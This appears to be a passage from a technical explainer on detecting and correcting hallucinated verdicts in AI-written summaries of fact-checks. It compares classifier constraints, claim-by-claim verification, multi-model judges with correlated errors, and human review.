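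If nobody has rated the claim, a separate classifier could restrict which ratings the summariser can choose. Suppose the summariser gives False a probability of 45%, True 30% and Mostly True 15%, while the classifier marks only True and Mostly True as plausible. Software can set the probabilities of the other ratings to zero and rescale the remaining two to 67% and 33%, so the summariser writes "True".

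Restricting the summariser to ratings close to a classifier's choice works only as well as the classifier. If software had allowed only the rating that Chen and colleagues' classifier chose, plus the neighbouring ones, it would have ruled out the correct rating for about a quarter of the claims. A classifier trained on the same unbalanced fact-checks as the summariser might also have the same bias towards False. Omitting the rating when the two models disagree would be safer, but it wouldn't catch errors that both make.

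### Correcting a finished summary

A program can also check each statement after the model has finished. In *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), a language model splits a summary into separate claims and estimates the probability that the source supports each one. The probability that the whole summary is correct is the product of these estimates:

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_i$$

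If five sentences each have a probability of 0.95 and the verdict sentence has 0.10, multiplying them gives the summary 0.08, so one wrong verdict is enough to make it look suspicious. This method assumes that errors are independent. It also penalises length, since even six sentences at 0.95 give only 0.74. For hallucinated verdicts, a developer could expand the verdict sentence to say what is true or false, then look at the estimate for that sentence alone.

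The method was 76.2% accurate at recognising summaries with inserted errors when GPT-4 was the checker. George and Stuhlmüller then applied it to summaries of scientific abstracts and inspected about 100 of its judgements. They agreed with GPT-4 every time it accepted a claim, but only 66% of the time when it rejected one. Automatic rewriting could therefore change some correct verdicts.

Asking models to revise the rejected claims reduced the estimated number of hallucinations per summary from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4 and from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2. Checking claims separately seems to matter, because when GPT-4 criticised and revised its summaries as a whole, the number of detected hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13.

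*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a newer system that uses several models and more sources. Qwen-Plus extracts the claims from a news summary. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat then compare each claim with the article, Wikipedia and web search results, and score it from 0 (supported) to 1 (contradicted). If the average score is above 0.5, Qwen-Plus rewrites the claim with as few changes as possible.

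The test had 43 correct summaries and 57 with an inserted error. The system left the correct ones unchanged, which is important for a tool that edits published text. But the factuality score of the faulty ones rose only from 67 to 69 out of 100, and the overall score from 81 to 82. When Llama 3.3 replaced Qwen-Plus, the system made no edits.

Human ratings of factual reliability improved more, from 3.72 to 4.08 on a five-point scale. This is hard to reconcile with the other results, because the system changed only a small fraction of the summaries. If it had changed 5 of the 50 summaries that people rated, those 5 would have needed to gain an average of 3.6 points each to raise the overall average that much.

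The design would also need changes for fact-checks. It gives the judges only the first 2,000 characters of the article, little more than a third of an average PolitiFact article, so they may not see the deciding evidence. Averaging the scores can also hide an error that only one judge notices. If one judge gives a sentence 0.9 and the other gives it 0, the average is 0.45 and the sentence stays.

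### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If the model that checks a summary has the same bias as the model that wrote it, it may approve the error or even introduce it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that models from the same family often share gaps in knowledge. George and Stuhlmüller's results show how this can distort an evaluation. The table gives the number of hallucinations reported per ChatGPT summary, by which model criticised the summary and which judged the result.

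| Critic | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Having ChatGPT criticise its own summaries removed about a third of the hallucinations by ChatGPT's count, but made them slightly worse by GPT-4's. Each model's counts showed the most improvement when that model had also been the critic. GPT-4 may have been the better critic, but a developer who used only ChatGPT would have concluded that self-correction worked.

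Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits how much it helps to use several of them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. They were 91% to 93% accurate, but made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges with that correlation are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

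Hossain and colleagues also tested a group of ten smaller judges and estimated that it provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were less similar between frontier models and smaller models, with a correlation of just 0.07, so combining them gave more independent evidence. But this didn't always improve decisions. A majority vote of the three frontier models alone was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11.

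For fact-checks, if the judges share a preference for "False", their agreement on that verdict is weak evidence that it is right. Testing them on true claims with known ratings would reveal such a preference. A program that compares the verdict word with the fact-checker's recorded rating avoids the problem because it doesn't have to judge the claim.

### Human review

People make errors too, especially without relevant expertise. When George and Stuhlmüller hired non-experts to evaluate academic claims, the reviewers agreed on only 38% of the unsupported ones. The researchers thought they would have missed many subtle errors themselves without GPT-4's criticisms. Xie and Ni's three evaluators, who had graduate training in journalism, communication or information science, agreed much better, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. However, the two figures measure agreement differently, and judging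 a news summary is probably easier than judging academic claims.

Checking a verdict sentence is a narrower task than finding every error in a summary. An editor can read the article, choose a rating and compare it with the model's. The editor should choose before seeing the model's rating, which could otherwise influence the choice, as chatbots' verdicts influenced readers in experiments by He and colleagues.
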